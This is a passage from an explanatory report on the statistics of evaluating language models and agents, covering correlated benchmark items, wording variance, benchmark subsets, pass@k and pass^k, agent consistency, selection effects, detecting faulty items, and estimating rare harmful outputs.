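The formula assumes that all items are equally informative and that c stays the same as the benchmark grows, so that new items are as closely related to the old ones as the old ones are to each other. Adding questions on fish and reptiles lowers c, and the returns diminish more slowly. Using a language model to write variations on existing questions may raise c. In Bean and colleagues' review, 48% of the benchmarks used synthetic examples to increase their size.

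The correlation matters only if the benchmark covers a narrower range of topics than the population. If the evaluator draws each question separately from all of zoology, some will be about birds, but their marks are still independent and the usual error bar is correct.

Measuring c is difficult. Analysts can't tell from one model's marks how its results would vary together across other possible sets of topics, so they compare many models and check which items the models tend to get right or wrong together, after allowing for each model's overall ability. This assumes that the correlation across models also applies to a single model. With 70 models, the correlation between two unrelated items has a standard deviation of about 0.12 by chance. Averaging over all 19,900 pairs of 200 items reduces this to about 0.0009, nearly as large as the c of 0.001 in the example. Analysts therefore can't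 use a small pilot set to predict how quickly returns will diminish.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, found that such leftover correlations are common. They analysed the results of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks. They tried six ways of explaining the marks by underlying abilities, such as one general ability or a separate ability for each benchmark. Some items remained correlated under all six explanations. They also warn that many of the models are modified versions of a few originals, so the models aren't independent either, which makes small correlations between items even harder to measure.

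### METR's task families

METR's time horizons show how an evaluator can allow for clusters and repeats together. In a March 2026 note, METR describes about 230 tasks in about 80 families. Each family contains between 1 and 20 similar tasks, and a model typically attempts each task eight times. METR calculates its confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which imitates repeating the whole measurement by resampling the data at every level:

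1. Draw as many families as there are in the data, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Within each of these families, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each of these tasks, draw attempts in the same way.
4. Fit the success curve to the resulting data and record the time horizon.

The interval spans the middle 95% of the horizons recorded over many rounds of resampling. If METR resampled only the attempts, the interval would apply only to these exact tasks. If it resampled tasks but ignored families, it would treat 20 similar tasks as 20 independent ones.

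METR also limits the influence of large families by weighting each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a family with one task, instead of 16 times as much.

The resulting intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions. The note's author considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, larger than the choice of statistical model. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when the roughly 15% of tasks that are public were excluded. Most of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, five AI research tasks on which the model did very well.

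The bootstrap can only resample the task families that METR already has. It can't add tasks that take a person more than 30 hours, because the set has none, or tasks that require negotiating with other people, if the set lacks those too. The intervals therefore reflect the chance variation from drawing these 80 families from a population of similar ones, but not selection bias in how METR found them.

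### Different wordings of one item

So far, each item has had one prompt, but users may word the same item differently, such as "What is 15% of 80?" or "Find fifteen percent of eighty". Each wording has its own p_i, so wording is a level between items and repeats.

Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of answering one wording of an item correctly and a 0.5 chance with another. Its average accuracy across the two wordings is 0.7. The variance between the wordings is 0.04, and the average variance of a response to a fixed wording is (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17. These add up to 0.21, which is the variance of one mark when the wording is also chosen at random. An evaluator who repeats only the first wording can estimate the 0.9 accurately but gets no measurement of the model's accuracy on the second.

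*Brittlebench* divides the variance of a mark across a whole benchmark into three parts:

- differences between items, after averaging over wordings and runs
- differences between wordings of the same item, after averaging over runs
- differences between runs with the same wording

The study altered questions from widely used benchmarks by adding typing errors, extra spaces or quotation marks, giving the model a persona, or paraphrasing. It measured how often the mark changed between versions of the same question. These changes in the mark accounted for about half of the total variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They accounted for over half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while differences between items accounted for more of it on the other four multiple-choice tests.

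These figures are upper limits because each version got only one response, so they include randomness in the responses. The researchers assume that this randomness is small, because they used nearly deterministic settings where they could. If it is large, the method can mistake it for an effect of wording. Model B has a p_i of 0.6 for every item and wording, but if it gave one randomly sampled answer to each of many versions, almost all of its variance would appear to come from the wording. Two runs per version would be enough to separate the effect of wording from the randomness.

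The share also depends on which wordings the evaluator includes. The default setting for typing errors gives every word a 50% chance of being altered, a much higher error rate than most people's. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points under the most harmful word-level change, but only 0.4 under the most harmful paraphrase. Measuring sensitivity to wording therefore requires a population of wordings as well as a population of items, and the evaluator can choose a biased sample of either.

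### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory can handle several sources of variation together, such as the item, the wording and the judge. Each source is called a facet. In a generalizability study, the researcher varies the facets together and estimates how much variance each one causes. A decision study then uses these estimates to predict the standard error of other designs before they are run.

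Messing applies this method to language models. For n items, each asked in the same V wordings with K responses to each wording, a simplified version of Messing's formula is

Var(score) = Var(items)/n + Var(wordings)/V + Var(items × wordings)/(nV) + Var(responses)/(nVK)

Var(wordings) covers effects that a wording has on all items, such as when an instruction makes the model answer too hastily. Var(items × wordings) covers effects that differ between items, such as when a phrase in one question is ambiguous.

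Most benchmarks put every question into a single template, so V is 1. Adding items or repeats doesn't shrink that template's effect on the whole test, and the evaluator can't estimate the size of the effect from the marks. On MMLU, Messing found that average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. That range suggests a standard deviation of about 0.7 points between wordings, although some of the variation may be chance. The table shows what this would mean for a test with one template and one response per item.

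| Items | Usual standard error (points) | Including the choice of wording | Actual coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 94% |
| 12,000 | 0.3 | 0.8 | about 60% |

Wording hardly matters on the small test but is the main source of error on the large one. Messing's simulations show the same pattern, with the usual intervals missing the true value more often as the number of items grows.

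The 2.7% that Messing found for wording on MMLU is compatible with the much larger shares in *Brittlebench*. Messing's figure is a share of the variance of an average over many items and wordings, while *Brittlebench* reports shares of the variance of a single mark, where item-specific effects haven't averaged out.

An evaluator can reduce the template's effect without collecting more responses by randomly assigning several templates to the items. With four templates and one response per item, the standard deviation due to wording falls from 0.7 to 0.35 points. If each item had its own independently chosen wording, the usual error bar would already include the effect of wording, because each new item would also have a new wording.

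The evaluator must also decide whether a facet, such as prompt wording, is fixed or random. A company whose product always uses the same template can treat wording as fixed and leave it out of the error bar. If users will write their own prompts, the evaluator should treat wording as random. Messing adds that different wordings should keep the task, answer format and scoring the same, because otherwise they may measure different abilities. For example, BigCodeBench presents the same programming tasks in two formats, "complete" and "instruct". A model's scores differ between them, and according to Stanford AIMS Lab, the change of format alters what the benchmark measures.

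### Choosing a subset of a benchmark

Running a large benchmark in full can be expensive, so evaluators often use only some of its items. The simplest method is to draw k of the N items at random. The average mark is then an unbiased estimate of the score on the full benchmark, and the chance in drawing the items gives it a standard error of about

√( s(1 − s)/k × (N − k)/(N − 1) )

where s is the full score. For a score of 50% on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a random 250 would give a standard error of 3.1 points.

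In a stratified sample, the evaluator draws a set number of items from each subject. This removes the risk of getting too many chemistry questions by chance, but if the numbers aren't proportional to the size of each subject, the evaluator has to weight the results.

Other methods select items using earlier models' results. Anchor Points groups items on which those models' confidence rises and falls together, then picks one from the centre of each group. The method tinyBenchmarks also picks items from the centres of groups, but forms them with an item response model.

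Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested these methods on the results of several hundred models. They measured how far apart two models' full scores must be for a subset to rank the pair correctly at least 80% of the time. With 10 items from MMLU, the models had to be at least 20 points apart for random subsets and 12.5 for tinyBenchmarks. Anchor Points did best on very small subsets, but no method could reliably rank models less than 3 points apart on MMLU or less than 6 on BIG-Bench Hard.

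At about 250 items, the advantage over random sampling had largely disappeared, and the smallest reliable difference was 2 points or less. With 1,000 items, Anchor Points did worst. At that size, many of its groups contained a single item and a few were very large, but each selected item counted equally.

Small subsets are particularly unreliable for comparing similar models. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, 51% of pairs differed by at most 5 points on MMLU-Pro, a gap too small for any 25-item subset to rank them consistently.

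*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of estimating a benchmark's full score from a subset of its items, using 70 benchmarks. The table shows each method's average error, in percentage points, when it kept 10% of the items.

| Method | Text (44 benchmarks) | Multimodal (16) | Agent (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor Points | 6.8 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 2.9 | 6.0 |
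| ZipBench | 3.0 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Random | 3.2 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| BestRand | 2.7 | 2.6 | 4.8 |

Anchor Points does badly here, although it ranked models well with the smallest subsets in the other study. These results are compatible because a subset that overestimates every model's score by 5 points still ranks the models correctly. Yauney and colleagues found that, with 100 items from MMLU-Pro, Anchor Points had larger errors than random sampling but ranked pairs of models more reliably.

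Random subsets are representative on average, but an occasional draw is much too easy or too hard. Ling and colleagues show that testing more models doesn't solve this, because models tend to fail the same items, so an easy subset raises all their scores. *HoloCosm* (2026) points out that evaluators usually draw one subset and keep using it, so an unlucky draw affects every later result.

Ling and colleagues' BestRand method reduces this risk. It runs a few inexpensive models on a larger pool of items, draws many random subsets from the pool, and keeps the one on which those models' average scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. With 10% of the items, it improved on a plain random subset by about half a percentage point. This may be worthwhile for a subset that an organisation will use for years, but for a single evaluation a random draw with an accurate error bar is usually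 enough.

All of these methods are designed to reproduce the score on the full benchmark, including any selection bias in the benchmark. A subset of the 5,000 exam questions that reproduced that score exactly would give the engineering firm an accuracy of 75%, when the model's accuracy on the firm's own calculations is 69%.

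## Uses that need per-prompt accuracy itself

A perfectly representative set of calculations would still give the engineering firm only an average accuracy. If its software will send the model the same prompt every night, the firm needs the accuracy on that prompt, p_i. A developer who wants to know which questions a model can't answer also needs per-prompt values, as does a safety team asking whether a particular request can ever produce a harmful reply. Unless they can read p_i from the token probabilities, they have to repeat each prompt, often many more times than evaluators usually do.

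### How many repeats one prompt takes

If c of K independent responses to a prompt are correct, the share c/K estimates p_i with a standard error of √(p_i(1 − p_i)/K). The table gives this error in percentage points. The last column covers the case where all K responses are correct, and gives the failure rate at which that would still happen 5% of the time.

| Responses (K) | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Standard error at p = 0.9 | Failure rate still possible after no failures |
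|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | 13 | 45% |
| 10 | 16 | 9 | 26% |
| 100 | 5 | 3 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.3% |

As a rough guide, observing no failures in K responses rules out failure rates above about 3/K. Showing that a prompt fails less than once in 1,000 attempts therefore takes about 3,000 responses without a failure.

Measuring p_i for a whole benchmark takes many responses. Sampling 100 responses to each of 198 items requires 19,800 in total, and the standard error for a single item can still be 5 points. One response to each of 19,800 different items would estimate population accuracy with a standard error of at most 0.4 points.

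Small K also makes lists of the hardest items unreliable. Suppose a model has a p_i of 0.5 on all 500 items of a benchmark and gives ten responses to each. About five items will have no more than one correct response, and about five will have nine or more. The bottom five are no harder for the model than the rest, so studying them would not show an evaluator what makes an item difficult.

### Borrowing strength from other items

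If the evaluator has repeated every item, the beta-binomial estimate used earlier, (a + c)/(a + b + K), can improve on c/K. In effect, it adds a + b imaginary responses to each item, a of them correct. The evaluator can set a/(a + b) to the average score and a + b to the within-item variance divided by the between-item variance.

If the p_i follow the beta distribution, the imaginary responses reduce error as much, on average, as the same number of real ones. The table shows the typical error of both estimates with five responses per item, for the three populations from the earlier pooling illustration.

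| Population of per-prompt accuracies | a + b | Error of c/K (points) | Error of beta-binomial estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all close to 0.6 | 100 | 22 | 5 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 2 | 18 | 15 |
| Mostly near 0 or 1, like GPT-4.1 on LeetCode | 0.28 | 10 | 10 |

Borrowing results from other problems helps most when a model has similar accuracy on all of them, because the average is then a good estimate for each one. When a model always solves some problems and never solves others, its results on one problem are little help in estimating its accuracy on another.

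The method also assumes that the evaluator has no information that distinguishes one item from another. In the first population, an item with a wrong answer key might have a p_i of zero. After five failures in five attempts, its estimate would still be 60/105, because the formula attributes the failures to chance. The average error over all items would be small, but the estimate for this item would be too high by 0.57. If the evaluator knows that some items are different, such as the geometry questions in a mathematics test, they can fit a and b separately for each group. Someone who depends on one particular prompt should test that prompt repeatedly.

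### Success over several attempts

For users who can try again after a failure, the relevant measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A programmer with a good set of tests, for example, can ask for ten solutions and keep one that passes. Other users need every attempt to succeed, as when an agent issues refunds to customers, and for them the relevant measure is pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed.

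For one item, these are

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p_i)^k  and  pass^k = p_i^k

and a benchmark reports their averages over items. Models A and B from the earlier sections both have an average accuracy of 60%, but they differ greatly over five attempts.

| | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (p_i = 1 on 60% of items, 0 on the rest) | 60% | 60% |
| Model B (p_i = 0.6 on every item) | 99% | 8% |

Single responses therefore can't determine either measure, and putting the average of 0.6 into the formulas would give model B's results for both models.

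With K responses to an item, c of them correct, the unbiased estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(K − c, k)/C(K, k)  and  pass^k = C(c, k)/C(K, k)

where C(K, k) again counts the possible groups of k responses. The fraction in the first formula is the share of those groups that contain no correct response. For example, if two of five responses are correct, three of the ten possible pairs contain no correct response and one contains two, so pass@2 is 0.7 and pass^2 is 0.1. The formulas need K to be at least k. Milletarì and Kundu credit the first to the 2021 paper that introduced the HumanEval programming benchmark, and the second to τ-bench, a simulation of customer service.

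Using c/K in place of p_i biases estimates of pass@k downward and estimates of pass^k upward. In the example, c/K is 0.4, and the formula 1 − (1 − 0.4)² gives 0.64 instead of 0.7.

The unbiased estimates are meant to be averaged over many items and can mislead for a single one. *AgentWorld* (2026), a system for testing agents, illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. The formula gives a pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2%, which *AgentWorld* interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 0.8, that chance is 0.8^8, or about 17%. The formula would give 20% after 9 successes and 100% after 10, and its estimates average about 17% only over repeated sets of trials.

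### How reliable current agents are

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. An attempt succeeded only if the agent left the company's records in the right state, with no missing or extra changes. The last column below follows from the first two.

| Model | Successful attempts | Tasks completed all 20 times | Share of successes on tasks that never failed |
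|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

Claude Opus 5 led Kimi-K3 by 9 points on single attempts but by 30 points on the share of tasks completed on every attempt. The Qwen model completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once, and it had both successes and failures on more than three-quarters of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 was closer to model A. If it had a 66.5% chance of completing each task on any attempt, it would complete only about 0.03% of them 20 times in a row.

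Requiring 20 successes in 20 attempts is a demanding standard, because an agent with a 97% chance of succeeding on a task still fails at least once almost half the time. Even so, an agent with an 86% chance meets the standard 5% of the time. Part of the variation between attempts may come from the simulated customer, whose replies can differ.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar gap on tasks repeated five times. Agents passed 19.3% of individual runs but passed all five runs on only 13.8% of tasks. They passed 24 tasks at least once, and 12 of those every time. Measured consistency also changed between rounds of testing. With the same configuration, the Sonnet model's results varied across repeats on 25.3% of 87 tasks in one round and on 46.0% of 50 tasks drawn from the same set in another.

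In a broader Princeton University study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used twelve metrics in four groups: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety. They ran each task five times on GAIA and on 26 τ-bench tasks with independently verified scoring. The models, 14 in the preprint and 15 in the final version, were released over about two years. Accuracy rose steadily in that time, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on other runs, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

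Outcome consistency, the metric closest to p_i, averages (2p̂_i − 1)² over tasks, where p̂_i is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if its five results are identical, and the score falls to 0 for an even split. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the preprint's formula mistakenly gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results. It compared a variance that included the K/(K − 1) correction with one that did not, so four successes out of five scored no better than three.

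The corrected formula describes the observed runs, and its score still depends on how many there are. An agent with a p_i of 0.5 on every task should score 0, but with five runs per task it would score 0.2 on average, because some tasks' results look consistent by chance. Scores from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy, because an agent that nearly always fails is very consistent. In the tracker, the least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while an agent with 50.3% accuracy scores 0.55. Given its accuracy, the first agent could not have scored below 0.44. A faulty task can also raise the score, because even a capable agent will fail it every time.

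Only some of the twelve metrics need repeated runs. Robustness to rewording, for example, doesn't need them because it is the ratio of average accuracy on reworded prompts to average accuracy on the originals. An agent that solved half the tasks only with the original wording and the other half only with the new wording would get a perfect score, although its success on every task depended on the wording. The study set the temperature to zero wherever models allowed it, so its results may not carry over to agents that run with ordinary sampling.

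In March 2026 the group sent its findings to NIST, whose draft guidance on automated benchmarks treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that repeated trials should be a basic requirement, because developers can more easily fix failures that always occur on the same tasks. This is a good reason to repeat tasks when someone plans to deploy an agent without supervision, but a weaker one when a benchmark only compares average ability.

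### Sorting prompts by difficulty

Developers often train models on problems with checkable answers, rewarding correct attempts. Some training methods estimate p_i for each problem from a few responses, then skip or emphasise problems according to their difficulty. An earlier study labelled some hard problems "unlearnable" because the model occasionally solved them but barely improved with training. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable such labels are, using a small Qwen model and 1,023 competition mathematics problems. It counted a problem as hard if its p_i was 0.1 or less.

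An estimate from a few responses often puts a problem on the wrong side of such a threshold. With eight responses, a problem is labeled hard only if all eight are wrong. A problem with a p_i of 0.05 would miss that label 34% of the time, and one with a p_i of 0.2 would be labeled hard 17% of the time.

Chakma and colleagues measured reliability by making the list of hard problems twice and dividing the number of problems on both lists by the number on at least one. They estimated the distribution of the p_i without assuming it was a beta distribution, then used the estimate to predict this ratio for different numbers of responses.

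| Responses per problem | Predicted agreement between two lists |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| about 40 | 0.80 |
| 128 | 0.88 |
| 242 | 0.90 |
| 2,111 | 0.95 |

The last two rows are rough projections because they go beyond the 128 responses per problem in Chakma and colleagues' data. Before collecting the data to test their predictions, Chakma and colleagues predicted an agreement of 0.81 with 40 responses and 0.84 with 64. They measured 0.85 and 0.87.

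Agreement between lists also depends on how an evaluator combines the responses. Two lists that each used a single estimate from 128 responses per problem had an agreement of 0.877. Agreement fell to 0.791 when the researchers split the 128 responses into four blocks of 32 and required all four blocks to label a problem as hard. The four-block rule misses more problems that belong on the list. For a problem with a p_i of 0.05, a single estimate from 128 responses gives the correct label 99% of the time and a block of 32 does so 93% of the time, but all four blocks give the correct label only 74% of the time. Adding more blocks would exclude still more problems that belong on the list.

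Much of the apparent difference between training runs was also sampling noise. Lists from independently trained models had an agreement of 0.751 with 32 responses per problem, but two lists from the same model had an agreement of only 0.798. Resampling one model therefore reproduced about 81% of the disagreement between independently trained models.

The problems labelled unlearnable still improved, at roughly a third of the rate of those labelled learnable. Unreliable labels may nevertheless do little harm in training. Two labelling rules that removed 5.0% and 27.6% of the usable training signal produced models that scored within one percentage point of each other, although the experiment was too small to rule out a difference of that size.

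### Choosing items by a single response

The earlier study had also set aside problems on which the model earned no reward during training. Chakma and colleagues set aside 218 problems by this rule, and the model later solved 116 of them at least once in 128 attempts. A few failures don't show that p_i is zero, so anyone who selects items because the model failed them should expect it to solve some on the next run.

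Suppose the p_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an evaluator keeps only the items that a model failed once. Items with a low p_i are more likely to be in this group, but many others got there by bad luck. The average p_i among the failed items is

E[p | failed] = E[p(1 − p)] / (1 − μ)

or the within-item variance divided by the overall failure rate. Here it is (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3. If the evaluator runs the same model again on these items, its score will "improve" from 0 to 33% with no change in the model. On the items it passed, the score will fall from 100% to 67%.

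The size of this effect depends on the model's consistency. The score on the failed items stays at zero for model A but rises to model B's usual accuracy of 60% for model B. With the variances measured for GPT-4.1 on LeetCode, it would rise to about 14%.

*A Trust Layer* shows the effect in real data. For every model tested, tasks with a recorded pass but varying results scored lower on average when run again. Across all tasks, the average change was close to zero.

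A developer can easily mistake random variation between responses for progress. Suppose a team collects the questions its product got wrong, rewrites the instructions, and finds that the new version answers a third of them correctly. The old version might have done equally well on a second attempt. To find out, the team has to run both versions again on those questions and exclude the responses it used to select them.

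Benchmark authors who want a hard test deliberately choose questions that models fail. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models. A question with a short exact answer advanced only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. After more than 70,000 logged attempts, about 13,000 questions passed this check and went to human reviewers.

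In the published evaluation, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are partly by design. They attribute the remaining successes to "inherent noise in model inference", because a model may guess right one time and wrong another. They decided not to filter out questions that models sometimes answer correctly more aggressively, and they warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. They are right, since a model can gain a few points merely from a second attempt at questions it once failed.

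The filter also makes comparisons unfair to the models used for filtering. In the earlier example with evenly spread p_i, suppose a second model has the same average accuracy, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' p_i. On the questions that the first model failed, the first model will score 33% on a rerun and the second 42%. This 9-point gap comes entirely from the choice of questions. Filtering with one group of models and comparing only models outside it would remove the gap, provided that none of the compared models resembled the filtering models more than the others did.

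### Finding faulty items

Selecting questions that models fail also favors questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong key. If the models fail all 50 and 150 of the other 950, wrong keys rise from 5% of the submitted questions to 25% of the selected ones. Human reviewers then have to find these errors, which is hard when the questions are at the limit of expert knowledge.

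*HLE-Verified* (2026), a checked and revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, suggests that the original contained many errors. Eight leading models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher on the revised benchmark. They gained 30 to 40 points on the items whose original question or answer was wrong.

Repeated responses can help to find such items. A model tends to give many different wrong answers to questions that are hard for it, so an item is worth checking if a capable model keeps giving the same "wrong" answer. Zhang and colleagues applied this idea to GSM8K, using 50 responses per question from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They selected questions on which at most 10% of the responses were correct and the final answers largely agreed. They measured agreement by the sum of q × log q over the different answers, where q is each answer's share of the responses. The sum is 0 if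 all the answers are the same, and they required it to be at least −0.8. An 80/10/10 split between three answers gives −0.64 and meets this threshold, while an even split between five answers gives −1.61 and is excluded.

Only 18 questions met both conditions. Zhang and colleagues checked them by hand and found that 8 (44.4%) had a wrong answer key or more than one reasonable interpretation. They estimated GSM8K's overall error rate at about 5%, so a flagged question was about nine times as likely to be faulty as a random one. But 5% of 1,319 questions is about 66, so the method probably found only a small part of the errors. It can't find ambiguous questions on which the model's answers vary, or wrong answer keys that the model matches.

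Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, looked for items on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones by more than chance would explain. They collected 20 responses to each item from each of six models, ordered from weakest to strongest. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, they flagged 4% to 8% of the items, depending on the group of models. Their test can flag up to 5% of sound items by chance, so most of the flagged items may be false alarms.

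On GPQA, the method flagged 48% to 58% of the items, but half of the benchmark probably isn't faulty. The questions are hard and multiple-choice, and most of the test models were small, so a stronger model may have chosen a tempting wrong option more consistently while a weaker one guessed. Hu and colleagues treat a flag only as a reason to review an item. Repeated responses reveal the pattern, but a person still has to read the question to judge whether it is faulty.

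### Rare failures

Some failures, such as a reply that helps someone cause serious harm, matter even if they happen once in a million responses. Let q_i be the probability of such a failure on prompt i. If users send N requests, the expected number of failures is N × E[q], where E[q] is the average of q_i over real traffic. The spread of q_i between prompts doesn't change this number, but it matters to anyone who sends the same prompt repeatedly.

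Suppose two chatbots each fail once in 10,000 requests on average. The first fails with probability q_i = 0.0001 on every prompt. The second always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never fails on the others. Someone who sends the first chatbot the same prompt 1,000 times has a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one failure. With the second, either every response fails or none does, depending on the prompt. The second chatbot's developer may be able to find the bad prompts and block them, but this wouldn't work for the first because it is equally likely to fail on every prompt.

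To estimate E[q], the developer should test many different prompts from real traffic. If 30,000 random prompts produce no failures with one response each, the 3/K rule gives an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the average failure rate. Sending 100 prompts 300 times each would also take 30,000 responses, but would have only a 1% chance of including any of the second chatbot's bad prompts.

The expected number of failures differs from the chance of at least one. With a million requests a day and a failure rate of one in a million, one failure is expected per day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats these two numbers as equal in an introductory example, although the approximation works only when both are small.

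Their main experiment shows how much a single response can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models trained to refuse them. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests with one greedy response per request, and at least one harmful reply to 74.0% with 10,000 sampled responses per request. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Another language model judged which replies were harmful, and its mistakes could explain part of this increase. If the judge wrongly marked one in 10,000 harmless replies as harmful, it would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests when each was sampled 10,000 times, even if the tested model never failed. Claims about rare failures therefore require a scorer whose error rate is far below the failure rate, or a person who checks the flagged replies.

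Measuring a small q_i by ordinary repeated sampling takes many responses. If q_i is 0.0001, 500 responses will contain no failure 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues instead use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They alter the model so that it fails more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each failure by the original model's probability of producing that response divided by the altered model's. For example, if the altered model produces a certain failure 20% of the time and the original does so 0.01% of the time, each occurrence counts as 0.0005 of a failure. The average per response is then 0.2 × 0.0005 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate.

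This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It requires access to the model's internal workings, so outside evaluators can't use it on a model they reach only through a company's service. The researchers also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could change q_i by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be of little use in predicting how the model will respond to the next user, who will phrase the request differently.

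In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure q_i for each of many prompts. These probabilities can show that some prompts are riskier than others even when a test with one response per prompt finds no failures. To estimate how the highest q_i grows as more prompts are included, the researchers apply a transformation suggested by the statistics of extreme events to the ten highest values, fit a straight line to the results, and extend it to the number of prompts expected in use. They can then use a test of 1,000 prompts to forecast the q_i of the riskiest prompt among 100,000.

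In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues read q_i from the token probabilities of a specific harmful answer, which avoided thousands of repeated samples but ignored other ways of phrasing the same answer. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure across all requests were less precise, and those made from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. That may be accurate enough to distinguish a failure expected once a day from one expected once a decade, but not to certify that a model meets a strict limit.

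The forecasts depend heavily on the ten riskiest prompts in the test, so a different sample of prompts can give a different forecast. They also rely on future users sending the same kinds of prompts, but people who want to misuse a model will change their requests when the first ones fail. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, whereas a popular model may receive billions of requests. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes borrowing more methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry, and describes the study of rare events in language models as still at an early stage.
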